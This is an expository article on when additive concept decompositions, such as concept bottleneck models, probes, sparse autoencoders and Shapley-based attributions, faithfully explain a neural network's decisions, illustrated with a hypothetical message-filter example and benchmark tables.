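# When a weighted sum of concepts is a faithful account of a model's decision

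## Weighted sums of concepts as explanations of a decision

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a message, into an output by passing it through layers of arithmetic. The numbers that a layer computes for one input are its activations. There may be thousands of them, and none comes with a meaning attached. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how such models reach their outputs, therefore often restates a decision in terms of concepts: properties that a person can name, such as "has a hooked beak" or "contains an insult". In a common form of this restatement every concept has a score for the input at hand and a weight, and the products add up to the output:

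output = constant + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ (+ residual)

The concept score s measures how strongly a concept is present, and the concept's contribution is its weight times its score. Some methods add a residual for the part of the output that the named concepts don't account for. Together, the contributions and any residual form an additive concept decomposition. It is easy to read because each concept raises or lowers the output by a definite amount, but it can misdescribe how the model decided in ways that can't be seen from the arithmetic.

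### A message filter, line by line

A hypothetical forum filter for abusive messages scores each message from 0 to 1 on three concepts: insult, threat and quotation (the writer is repeating someone else's words). It starts from a constant of −2.0 and blocks the message if the total exceeds zero. A user writes, "He called me 'a worthless idiot' in front of everyone."

| Term | Score | Weight | Contribution | Running total |
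|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Insult | 0.9 | +3.0 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Threat | 0.1 | +4.0 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Quotation | 0.8 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The total is −0.9, so the filter allows the message. A reader would conclude that the filter detected an insult, counted it heavily towards blocking, but discounted it because the user was only reporting it. Without the quotation term, the total would be +1.1 and the filter would block the message.

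Threat has the largest weight in the table but almost no part in this decision, so a concept's weight alone doesn't show how much it contributed. The contributions also add up only on the scale of the total. If the filter converts its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, the quotation term lowers the probability of blocking from 75% to 29% here. For a message with a total of +5 before the same term, it would lower the probability from 99% to 95%.

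### Probes, directions and sparse penalties

A common source of concept scores is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier trained on a finished model's activations to predict whether a concept is present. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an original model f that maps an input x to an output, and a probe g that maps the model's activations at layer l, written f_l(x), to the property of interest. Researchers train the probe on its own labelled dataset. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate from one layer to the next.

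A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights form a vector, and moving the activations in that vector's direction, called a concept direction, raises the score. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as such directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have a direction, from a strong one, in which a layer's activations are approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that single directions describe badly.

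A language model computes a separate set of activations for each token (a piece of a word), so a probe on a whole message needs a rule for turning them into one score. The linear probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) average the score over all tokens, while those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) use only the last token.

An ordinary fit to thousands of activations gives nearly all of them some weight, which makes the result unreadable, so researchers add a penalty to the fit. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, where λ is a number the researcher picks. It drives many weights to exactly zero and leaves a sparse probe. The elastic net penalizes both the absolute weights and their squares. The two differ when scores move together. Suppose every insult in the filter's data contains a swear word and every swear word sits in an insult.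 Weights of 3 on "insult" and 0 on "swear word" then give the same totals as 1.5 on each. The L1 penalty is 3λ either way, but the squares sum to 9 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so the elastic net penalty is smaller when the weight is shared. Performance may not help in choosing a penalty. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used an L1 penalty for some probes and a purely squared one for others, and found no difference in performance when the type was varied.

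### Three origins of the sum

In some models the weighted sum is the last step of the computation. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concept scores from the input, and then a part called the head predicts the label from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one for 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts and 200 species as labels. Its head was a single linear layer, so each species had its own constant and 112 weights. For a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, they used a small three-layer network as the head, so the grade was not a weighted sum of the concept scores. Linear heads are by far the most common in the more than 100 works that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) review in *What's in the Bottle?*.

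The scores in a CBM can come from pretrained models instead of human annotation. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write descriptions of each class. It scored each description against an image with CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors in one shared space, and trained a linear layer on the scores. The paper also criticised an earlier design that adds a residual predictor from image features directly to the label, arguing that this combines a CBM with an ordinary opaque model and so undermines the explanation.

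A weighted sum can also be fitted after the fact to imitate a model's decisions. Suppose the forum's filter is a large language model with no concept layer. Researchers could score ten thousand messages for insult, threat and quotation, record how strongly the model favours blocking each one, and choose the weights whose totals best match the recorded strengths. The fitted sum is a surrogate for the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the established term fidelity for how well a surrogate mimics the original model's decisions. The fitting uses only inputs, scores and outputs, so many different computations inside the model could produce an equally good match.

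Other methods decompose an internal activation instead of an output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, plus an L1 penalty on the strengths of the directions for each input. The directions are named after training, based on the inputs that activate them most.

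*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpLiCE, a method that reverses that order by fixing the names first. Its vocabulary is 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in image captions. For each image, SpLiCE uses an L1 penalty to find sparse, non-negative weights that bring the weighted sum of the vocabulary's CLIP vectors close to the image's CLIP vector. Typically, 5 to 20 words and phrases have nonzero weights.

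Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that would guarantee such a sum: images contain few concepts, CLIP encodes only concepts, it encodes them linearly, and its image and text vectors agree. They tested linearity by placing two pictures on one canvas and rebuilding the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors. On ImageNet pictures, the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to the even average that linearity predicts. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt and real vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.76. These results suggest that CLIP is approximately linear, though the rebuilt vector still differs a good deal from the real one.

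A decomposed activation becomes an account of a decision only if the rest of the path is linear. If the output is b + v·h, and h is a sum of directions φᵢ with strengths αᵢ plus a remainder r, then

output = b + Σ αᵢ(v·φᵢ) + v·r

The strength αᵢ corresponds to the score, v·φᵢ to the weight, and v·r to the residual. No such formula follows for activations in the middle of a network, because they still have to pass through nonlinear layers. Even at the end of the network, the remainder can be large. SpLiCE kept much of CLIP's accuracy at matching images to class names, but its rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than those from a dictionary of random directions. The named concepts do not describe what is missing from the rebuilt vectors, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to non-semantic content in CLIP's vectors.

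### Correcting a concept, and three ways to train a CBM

In a concept intervention, the user of a CBM replaces a predicted concept score with the true value, or any other value, and recomputes the output. For example, a moderator who sees that the quotation marks in a message are there for sarcasm can change its quotation score from 0.8 to 0. With a linear head, the output changes by exactly the weight times the change in score: −2.5 × −0.8 = +2.0, which raises the total from −0.9 to +1.1. Koh and colleagues stress that they are changing a value inside the model and making no claim about what would happen if the concept changed in the world.

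How a CBM responds depends partly on its training, for which they compared three procedures.

- In independent training, one part learns to predict concepts from inputs, and the head learns to predict labels from the true concept values. The two meet only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the head then learns from its predictions, errors included.
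- In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A λ near zero gives an ordinary model with no concern for the concepts, and a very large λ approaches the sequential procedure.

On the bird task, label error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for a standard model. Joint training also had a slightly lower average concept error, at 3.1% compared with 3.4% for independent and sequential training. However, independently trained models benefited most from interventions, in which researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values. On the x-ray task, interventions even made a jointly trained model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse, because its head relied on scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

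### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The account of the quoted insult is plausible because a sensible moderator would reason that way, but this is not evidence of how the filter works. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful potentially the worst case. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that she mistakes for the model's reasoning. They also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

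Faithfulness also differs from accuracy, which compares the output with the correct answer. Faithfulness concerns the explanation and the model, so a mistaken decision can have a faithful explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better by trusting the model when content words were highlighted, but the highlights would still contain no information about how the model decided.

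They apply the same standard to models reputed to be interpretable by design. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. That degree remains difficult to measure. Researchers rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions from these tests vary across tasks and models.

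### Separate claims in one sum

For a weighted sum, the question of faithfulness breaks up into claims that a reader tends to accept all at once:

1. The sum reproduces the model's output.
2. The concepts combine additively, so that the effect of one does not depend on another.
3. The weights show what matters to the decision.
4. Each score means what its name says.
5. The model uses the information in the scores.

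The sum can reproduce the output perfectly even when any of the other conditions fails. For example, additivity fails if concepts score 0 or 1 and the real filter subtracts 2.5 only when a message contains both a quotation and an insult. If every quotation in the test messages happens to come with an insult, the additive formula still matches the filter on all of them. But suppose someone then reports a threat by quoting it, and the message contains no insult. The formula gives −2.0 + 4.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 and predicts that the message will pass, while the filter computes +2.0 and blocks it.

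The weights can mislead even when the weighted sum matches the model's output exactly. If insults and swear words always occur together in the data, a sum with all its weight on "insult" can perfectly match a filter that reacts only to swear words. Multiplying a concept's score by ten and dividing its weight by ten also leaves its contribution unchanged, so the size of a weight means little unless the scores share a scale.

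The concepts' names don't affect the arithmetic. If the "insult" score responds to harsh vocabulary of any kind, it still contributes 2.7 to the total. A score may also carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, all taken from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts record, and training can push that information into the "tumour grade" score. Knab and colleagues point out that a score of zero is also ambiguous, because it may mean weak evidence, evidence of absence, or no information.

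A CBM with a linear head guarantees some of this by construction. Its output is the weighted sum, so the scores combine additively in the head and any score with a nonzero weight affects the result. But only this last step is additive. If the concept predictor lowers the insult score whenever it finds quotation marks, the two concepts interact before the sum, and the table of contributions doesn't show this interaction.

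Belinkov objects that a probe is trained separately from the model, so a successful probe establishes a correlation between activations and a concept, but not whether the concept plays any part in the model's predictions. For example, Koh and colleagues trained models to predict the label and, as a side task, to make the last layer's activations predictive of the concepts. On the bird task, these models had the lowest label error of any tested, 16.2%, but their concept predictions were on a separate branch, off the route from input to label. In a message filter of that design, a moderator could set the insult score to any value without changing the decision.

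## Measuring whether the sum reproduces the model's output

A weighted sum that describes how a model decided should at least produce the model's output. To check this, researchers need a surrogate, meaning a rule that computes an output from the explanation alone, and a measure of distance between that output and the real one. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define the faithfulness error of an explanation as this distance added up over all inputs:

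error = ∫ d(φ(x), s(E(x))) dx

Here φ(x) is the model's output for input x, E(x) is the explanation, s is the surrogate and d is the distance. An error of zero means that the surrogate reproduces the model's output on every input. Researchers can't test every input, so they average the error over a test set. The additive formula for the forum filter would therefore score perfectly if no test message quoted a threat without an insult.

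Kumar and Ahuja study methods that look for concepts in a trained image classifier without using human labels. Each method produces a set of directions in the model's activation space, a score for each direction on a given image, and an importance for each direction and class, which corresponds to the weight in the sum.

### Why a complex surrogate flatters an explanation

Suppose the forum's moderators see scores and weights for insult, threat and quotation. A researcher tests this explanation by training a neural network to predict the filter's decisions from the three scores. The network can learn that an insult counts only outside quotation marks, and it may match the filter almost perfectly. But the moderators, who don't see the network, can only add up the weighted scores, and they will get different answers.

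Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate stands for the mental work a reader must do to get from the explanation to the output, so it should be as simple as possible. It should also use every part of the explanation, because errors in an unused part can't affect the result. The distance should cover all the model's outputs, including the classes it did not predict.

An older measure, the completeness score, fails these requirements. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a set of concepts is sufficient for a model's predictions. They train a function g to turn the concept scores back into activations, let the rest of the model continue from there, and compare accuracies:

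completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

If a two-class model is right 90% of the time and predictions made from the concept scores are right 80% of the time, completeness is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.75. In the experiments, g was a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each concept with its average gain across the sets of concepts it could join.

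A set of concepts can be complete, meaning that it contains enough information to recover the model's prediction, even when no weighted sum of those concepts reproduces the prediction. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, and the model computes their exclusive or (XOR). With two concepts, the output is 1 when exactly one of them is present. Both concepts together have a completeness of 1, and either one alone has a completeness of 0. Neither concept correlates with the output, so the best-fitting weighted sum gives both a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 every time.

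Completeness also measures how well concepts predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) analyzes the case of a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no model. There, the main term of the score reduces to how well the concept predicts the model's answer, so a concept that merely accompanies the real cause would score just as well.

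ICE, another concept-finding method, has its own measure, which rebuilds the activation from the concept scores and passes it through the model's final layer. The measure then checks the true class's logit (the class's total before conversion to a probability) and how often the top class stays the same. Neither this measure nor ConceptSHAP's uses the importance weights, so replacing every weight in the explanation with a random number would not change the reported faithfulness.

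### A linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), starts from the observation that a classifier's final layer is usually a weighted sum already. For class i, the layer multiplies the last activations h by a weight vector fᵢ and adds a constant bᵢ. Splitting fᵢ into its length and its direction vᵢ gives

yᵢ = bᵢ + ‖fᵢ‖ (vᵢ·h)

so that vᵢ·h has the role of a concept score and ‖fᵢ‖ that of its weight. SURF's surrogate does the same arithmetic with the K concepts of an explanation, using their scores pᵢₖ and importances αᵢₖ:

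ŷᵢ = bᵢ + Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ(h)

The surrogate has no parameters to train. SURF measures two errors between its output and the model's. The logit error is the mean absolute difference between the model's logit yᵢ and the surrogate's logit ŷᵢ over all classes and test images. For the probability error, SURF converts both sets of logits into probabilities, adds up the absolute differences for each image, halves the sum, and averages over images. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the surrogate gives them 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The differences are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, which add up to 0.60, so the error is 0.30. The surrogate has put 0.30 of the probability on a different class than the model did, although both give the first class the highest probability.

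Logit error and probability error each cover a weakness of the other. Logits have no fixed scale, so an error of 2 is hard to judge, and averaging over a hundred classes gives little weight to the error on the class the model chose. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but a confident model puts nearly all the probability on one class, so a surrogate can have a low error while getting the other classes wrong.

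Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose order from most to least faithful was clear in advance. They used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, adapted to Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. The best explanation used the model's own final-layer weights, with one direction per class. For a worse one, they kept the directions and drew the importances at random, and for the worst, they randomized both. The table gives the probability error under each surrogate and, in brackets, the share of images on which the top class matched.

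| Surrogate | Model's own weights | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |
| ICE | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |

As expected, ICE's surrogate missed the random importances entirely. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did far better with random directions than with the model's own. That result is damaging, but the cause is probably training more than complexity. A two-layer network could represent the right answer in the first column, so a 9% match suggests that the fit failed. SURF's zero in the first column was also guaranteed, because the "perfect" explanation has exactly the form of its surrogate. The informative result is that only SURF put the three explanations in the right order.

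The check also shows that a matching top class proves little. With random importances, the surrogate still picked the model's class 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were almost as wrong as when everything was random.

### The benchmark with five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept-finding methods on the same classifier. Each method could use five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder learned 505 directions shared by all classes, with five active at a time.

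| Method | How it finds concepts | Top class matches | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| ConceptSHAP | training for completeness | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CRAFT | non-negative factorization | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ICE | non-negative factorization | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| MCD | groups of directions (subspaces) | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
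| HU-MCD | subspaces from image segments | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| SAE | sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

CRAFT's probability error on this model was 0.878, close to the 0.883 of a fully random explanation, even though its top class matched the model's 90.6% of the time. ICE and the SAE match the top class almost equally often, but ICE's sums put 63% of the probability on the wrong classes, compared with 20% for the SAE's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, but then have to use those concepts to score images of every other class.

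The comparison somewhat favors MCD and HU-MCD, because Kumar and Ahuja set those methods' importances to values that make the sum match the model's output. ICE's importances come from a test of how sensitive a class is to a concept, and CRAFT's come from a variance analysis. Neither was designed to convert scores into logits. Part of ICE's error may therefore come from badly scaled weights on reasonable concepts, though it is still an error for anyone who reads the explanation as a sum.

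The ranking depends on the model too. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the SAE again had the lowest probability error on two other classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3, but the errors were 0.567 and 0.226, and its top class matched the model's only 62.4% and 72.0% of the time, respectively. For a model that estimated people's ages from photographs, the SAE's sums differed from the model's estimates by 3.67 years on average, while the model's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years.

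As the number of concepts per class grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both levelled off. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved slightly or got worse on at least one measure.

### The share left to a residual

A decomposition can reach zero error on any model if it includes a residual. Suppose an explanation of a blocked message has a constant of −2.0, an insult term of +0.4 and a residual of +2.7, for a total of +1.1. The total is exactly right, but the reader learns very little about the decision because the named concept accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.1 points above the constant, or 13%.

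ICE, MCD and HU-MCD reproduce the logits in full by including a remainder that has no interpretation and that the user never sees. MCD, for example, defines one extra "concept" that covers every direction its named subspaces leave out. Kumar and Ahuja set this remainder to zero before computing SURF. Because MCD's decomposition is otherwise exact, its probability error of 0.426 measures how much the remainder contributed. An explanation that includes a remainder needs to be reported with the error that results from removing it. The same applies to CBMs with a residual channel around their concepts.

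### Removing concepts and keeping them

Other tests change the model's computation instead of imitating it. In a comprehensiveness test, researchers remove the concepts with the largest contributions and measure how far accuracy falls. In a sufficiency test, they keep only those concepts and measure how much accuracy remains. *FACE* (2025) describes versions of both tests that cover the whole ranking of concepts. Concept deletion sets concepts to zero one after another, starting with the most important, and measures the area above the accuracy curve. Concept insertion starts with every concept at zero, restores them in order of importance, and measures the area below the curve.

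These tests can distinguish between explanations that reproduce the model's output about equally well. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compared four methods on photographs of the retina. All four had accuracies between 0.99 and 1.00 and insertion scores of 0.98, but their deletion scores ranged from 0.455 for ICE to 0.954 for the paper's own method.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, used deletion to check a model whose logits are sums of concept contributions by design. They placed an SAE inside an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only the SAE's concepts. They built the rest of the classifier from layers without constant terms, each of which multiplies a given input by a matrix of weights. Multiplying these matrices together gives one weight per concept, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit, even when the SAE is at an early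 layer. This design lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

However, the weights change with the input. Consider a filter that computes 3 × insult − 2.5 × quotation and replaces any negative result with zero. For the quoted insult from the forum, this gives 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7, so the two contributions add up to the output. But setting the insult score to zero lowers the output by only 0.7, not by its listed contribution of 2.7. An exact sum for one input doesn't predict what happens when a concept changes, so a deletion test on such a model provides information that the sum doesn't.

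Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran their test on 400 ImageNet images. They deleted concepts in order of contribution, and compared this with the orders given by two approximate measures of importance, saliency (based on gradients) and Sobol indices (based on variance). Deleting by contribution made the top logit and the accuracy fall faster, especially at early layers. The Sobol ranking was at a disadvantage because, with 8,192 or more concepts, the researchers could run only 4 sampling designs, whereas CRAFT uses 32.

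Some of the steepest falls came from deleting a few concepts that were active on every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which the SAE needs for every reconstruction. Deleting them badly disrupts the output but doesn't explain why the model classifies one image as a volleyball and another as a basketball. When the researchers kept these concepts in place, the sudden drop disappeared, and ranking the other concepts by contribution still gave the best deletion order.

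*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test for a CBM built on CLIP. The model scores the concepts in an image and, separately, in the text of each class name. A concept's contribution is the product of the two scores, up to a common scaling, and the class score is the sum of the five largest contributions. The unaltered model classified 81.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly. As a control, Shi and colleagues kept or removed the same number of concepts, chosen at random from those with positive contributions.

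| Number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

Results on bird photographs were similar. Removing the top three concepts cut accuracy from 76.5% to 7.6%, while removing three random ones cut it to 27.2%. The rows for one and three concepts are better evidence that a few concepts decide most cases than the figure for keeping the top five, because the model never adds up more than five contributions per class.

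Deleting concepts has a much weaker effect in some explanations of ordinary models. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removed the ten most influential concepts from CLIP's representation and changed only 16.9% of predictions on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The paper takes the steady rise from 5.9% with one concept removed to 16.9% with ten as confirmation that the concepts are causally involved. This is weak evidence, because removing more of almost anything tends to change more predictions. The other 83% of predictions could be unchanged because CLIP stores the same information in several places, or because its predictions depend mostly on something else.

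### The objection to deletion, and the replies

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. Researchers usually delete a concept by setting its score to zero, but a zero score may not mean the concept is absent, and the change may affect other concepts. The altered activations may also be unlike any that occurred in training, and a nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on those. A fall in accuracy could then come from the unusual activations instead of the loss of the concept.

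Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how testing a mechanism by changing activations can mislead. They built a small network with two classes and three hidden units, and shifted activations of class B by the average difference between the classes. The shift changed the decision to A, but in one of the two cases it did so only by activating the third unit, which was inactive for every natural input of either class. The experiment appeared to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. They also measured three common techniques on real models, including reconstruction by SAEs, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

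The choice of replacement can affect the result more than the choice of concepts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts of a language model that seemed to produce a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, 5% when it was each part's average output, and 3% when it was an output from a different input. A sufficiency figure therefore means little unless the replacement rule is reported with it. When the paper removed those parts instead, results under the three rules differed by no more than seven percentage points, so comprehensiveness may be the more robust test.

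When Shi and colleagues set every image concept without a positive label to zero, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.7% to 50.7%. Replacing all the scores with yes-or-no labels brought it to 49.4%. They attribute the second result partly to a shift in distribution and to gaps in the automatic labels. If unusual scores can lower accuracy by 30 points, they may also account for some of the damage in the removal tests.

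The random controls give deletion tests some support. Removing three random concepts also produces unusual activations, but accuracy was 47.8% afterwards, compared with 12.9% after removing the top three. The control is imperfect because the top concepts have larger contributions, so zeroing them may disturb the activation more. A less disruptive option is to replace values with ones taken from other inputs, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours because each such value occurs naturally. *Why Fake?* (2026) tested a detector of fake images by giving one image's activation the concept scores of another, and the detector's prediction followed the transplanted scores in 87.3% of cases. However, combining values that each occur naturally can still produce an unnatural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that if natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining one coordinate from each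 of two points can give a point as far as 1.41r from the centre.

Other fixes change the model or the input. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAR, which retrains the model on the altered inputs so that they no longer fall outside its training data, and ROAD, which fills the gaps with plausible content.

Grant and colleagues also point out that some departures are harmless, such as a change that the next layer multiplies by zero. The objection is weakest for a linear head, which has no hidden units to switch on. Removing a concept there changes the output by exactly that concept's contribution, so deletion only repeats the arithmetic of the sum. Deletion is most informative in the middle of a network, where the objection is also strongest. A result there is trustworthy only if it beats a matched control and holds up under more than one replacement.

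### Explanations that pass without explaining

SURF applies only to a model's final layer, because the path from earlier layers to the output is nonlinear. For earlier layers, researchers can feed an SAE's reconstruction into the remaining layers and compare outputs, as they often do with language models. But the surrogate then includes most of a neural network, so a good match no longer means that a reader could work out the output from the concepts.

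Even at the final layer, reproducing the model's output shows only that the weighted sum is arithmetically correct. A CBM with a linear head has zero error on both of SURF's measures by construction, even if its concepts have the wrong names or their scores suffer from leakage. High accuracy doesn't rule out these problems either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that random directions give about the same accuracy as an equal number of supposed concepts.

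The "perfect" explanation in SURF's randomization check has the same weakness. Its only concept for each class was the direction the model uses to recognise that class, so the explanation for classifying a photograph as a chair would be a high score for "chair".

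## Interactions between concepts

A weighted sum treats concepts as additive, so it misdescribes a model in which they interact, meaning that one concept's effect on the output depends on the value of another. For two concepts that are either absent (0) or present (1), let f(1,0) be the output when only the first is present, and so on. The size of the interaction is a difference of differences:

interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

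The interaction between two concepts is the effect of adding the first when the second is present, f(1,1) − f(0,1), minus its effect when the second is absent, f(1,0) − f(0,0). If the result is zero, the concepts combine additively.

In a simpler version of the forum filter, an insult adds 2 to the total unless the message quotes it. The output is f = 2I(1 − Q), where I stands for insult and Q for quotation. Adding an insult raises the output by 2 without a quotation and by 0 with one, so the interaction is 0 − 2 = −2.

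### Main effects and the remainder

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance) splits a function of several concepts into a constant, a main effect for each concept, and interaction terms for pairs and larger groups. For two concepts,

f(I, Q) = f₀ + f_I(I) + f_Q(Q) + f_IQ(I, Q)

When the concepts are independent, the constant f₀ is the average output, and a concept's main effect at a given value is the average output at that value minus f₀. The interaction term is what remains of the output after subtracting f₀ and the main effects.

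Suppose insults and quotations are independent and each occurs in half of all messages. The filter's average output is 0.5. It averages 1 on messages with an insult and 0 on messages without one, so the main effect of an insult is +0.5 when present and −0.5 when absent. The main effect of a quotation is −0.5 when present and +0.5 when absent. The constant and the two main effects add up to 0.5 + I − Q, which is also the weighted sum with the smallest mean squared error.

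| Message | Filter | Best additive fit | Filter minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Insult only | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Quotation only | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Quoted insult | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The filter's output has a variance of 0.75, and the two main effects and the interaction account for 0.25 each. The sum therefore explains two thirds of the variance, but it gives quotation a weight of −1 even in messages without an insult, where quotation has no effect on the filter's output. A moderator who read the weights would wrongly think that quoting a recipe makes a message safer.

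The share of variance explained also depends on the data. If only 10% of messages contain a quotation, the best sum becomes 0.1 + 1.8I − Q and explains 91% of the variance, although the filter and its interaction of −2 haven't changed. For a quoted insult, the sum now gives 0.9 where the filter gives 0. A high share may only mean that the exceptions are rare in the test set.

The XOR model from the previous section also has an interaction of −2, but both of its main effects are zero, so a weighted sum explains none of its variance.

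Concepts in real data are rarely independent. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) proves that a unique decomposition still exists for dependent scores if every combination of scores has a density bounded away from zero and infinity. In this decomposition, each interaction term averages to zero given the values of any smaller set of its concepts, so it can't contain an effect that belongs to a simpler term. The condition fails when two concepts always occur together, and the data then can't be used to separate their effects.

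### How Shapley values divide a joint effect

Shapley values can divide a single output among its concepts. For the quoted insult, the calculation starts from a message with neither concept and adds them one at a time. If the insult is added first, it raises the output by 2, and the quotation then lowers it by 2. If the quotation is added first, neither concept changes the output. Averaging the two orders gives +1 for the insult and −1 for the quotation.

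These values add up to 0, the change in the filter's output. A filter that computed I − Q would get the same two values for this message, but without the quotation it would output 1, and the real filter would output 2.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* to separate such effects. SHAP is a widely used method that explains a prediction with Shapley values for its input features. To calculate the interaction values, the method averages each pair's difference of differences over the sets of other features that could already be present, then gives half of the result to each member of the pair. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its halves of the interactions. For the quoted insult, the interaction of −2 splits into −1 and −1, so the main effects are 1 − (−1) = 2 for the insult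 and −1 − (−1) = 0 for the quotation, which matches the filter's rule.

However, they depend on the starting point. Lundberg and colleagues start from the model's average output and average over the features not yet added. On the evenly mixed messages, the quoted insult then gets Shapley values of +0.25 and −0.75, which add up to the output of 0 minus the average of 0.5. Separating the interaction gives +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the same three terms as the functional ANOVA.

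When limited to single concepts and pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each single concept only the effect of adding it to the empty starting point, and assigns the rest to the pairs. This gives the same result as SHAP interaction values for two concepts, but the results differ when three concepts act together. Suppose a filter adds 6 only if a message contains an insult, a threat and a person's name, and a message contains all three.

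| Rule | Each concept | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +2 | – | – |
| SHAP interaction values | −1 | +3 | – |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | +2 | – |
| Full decomposition | 0 | 0 | +6 |

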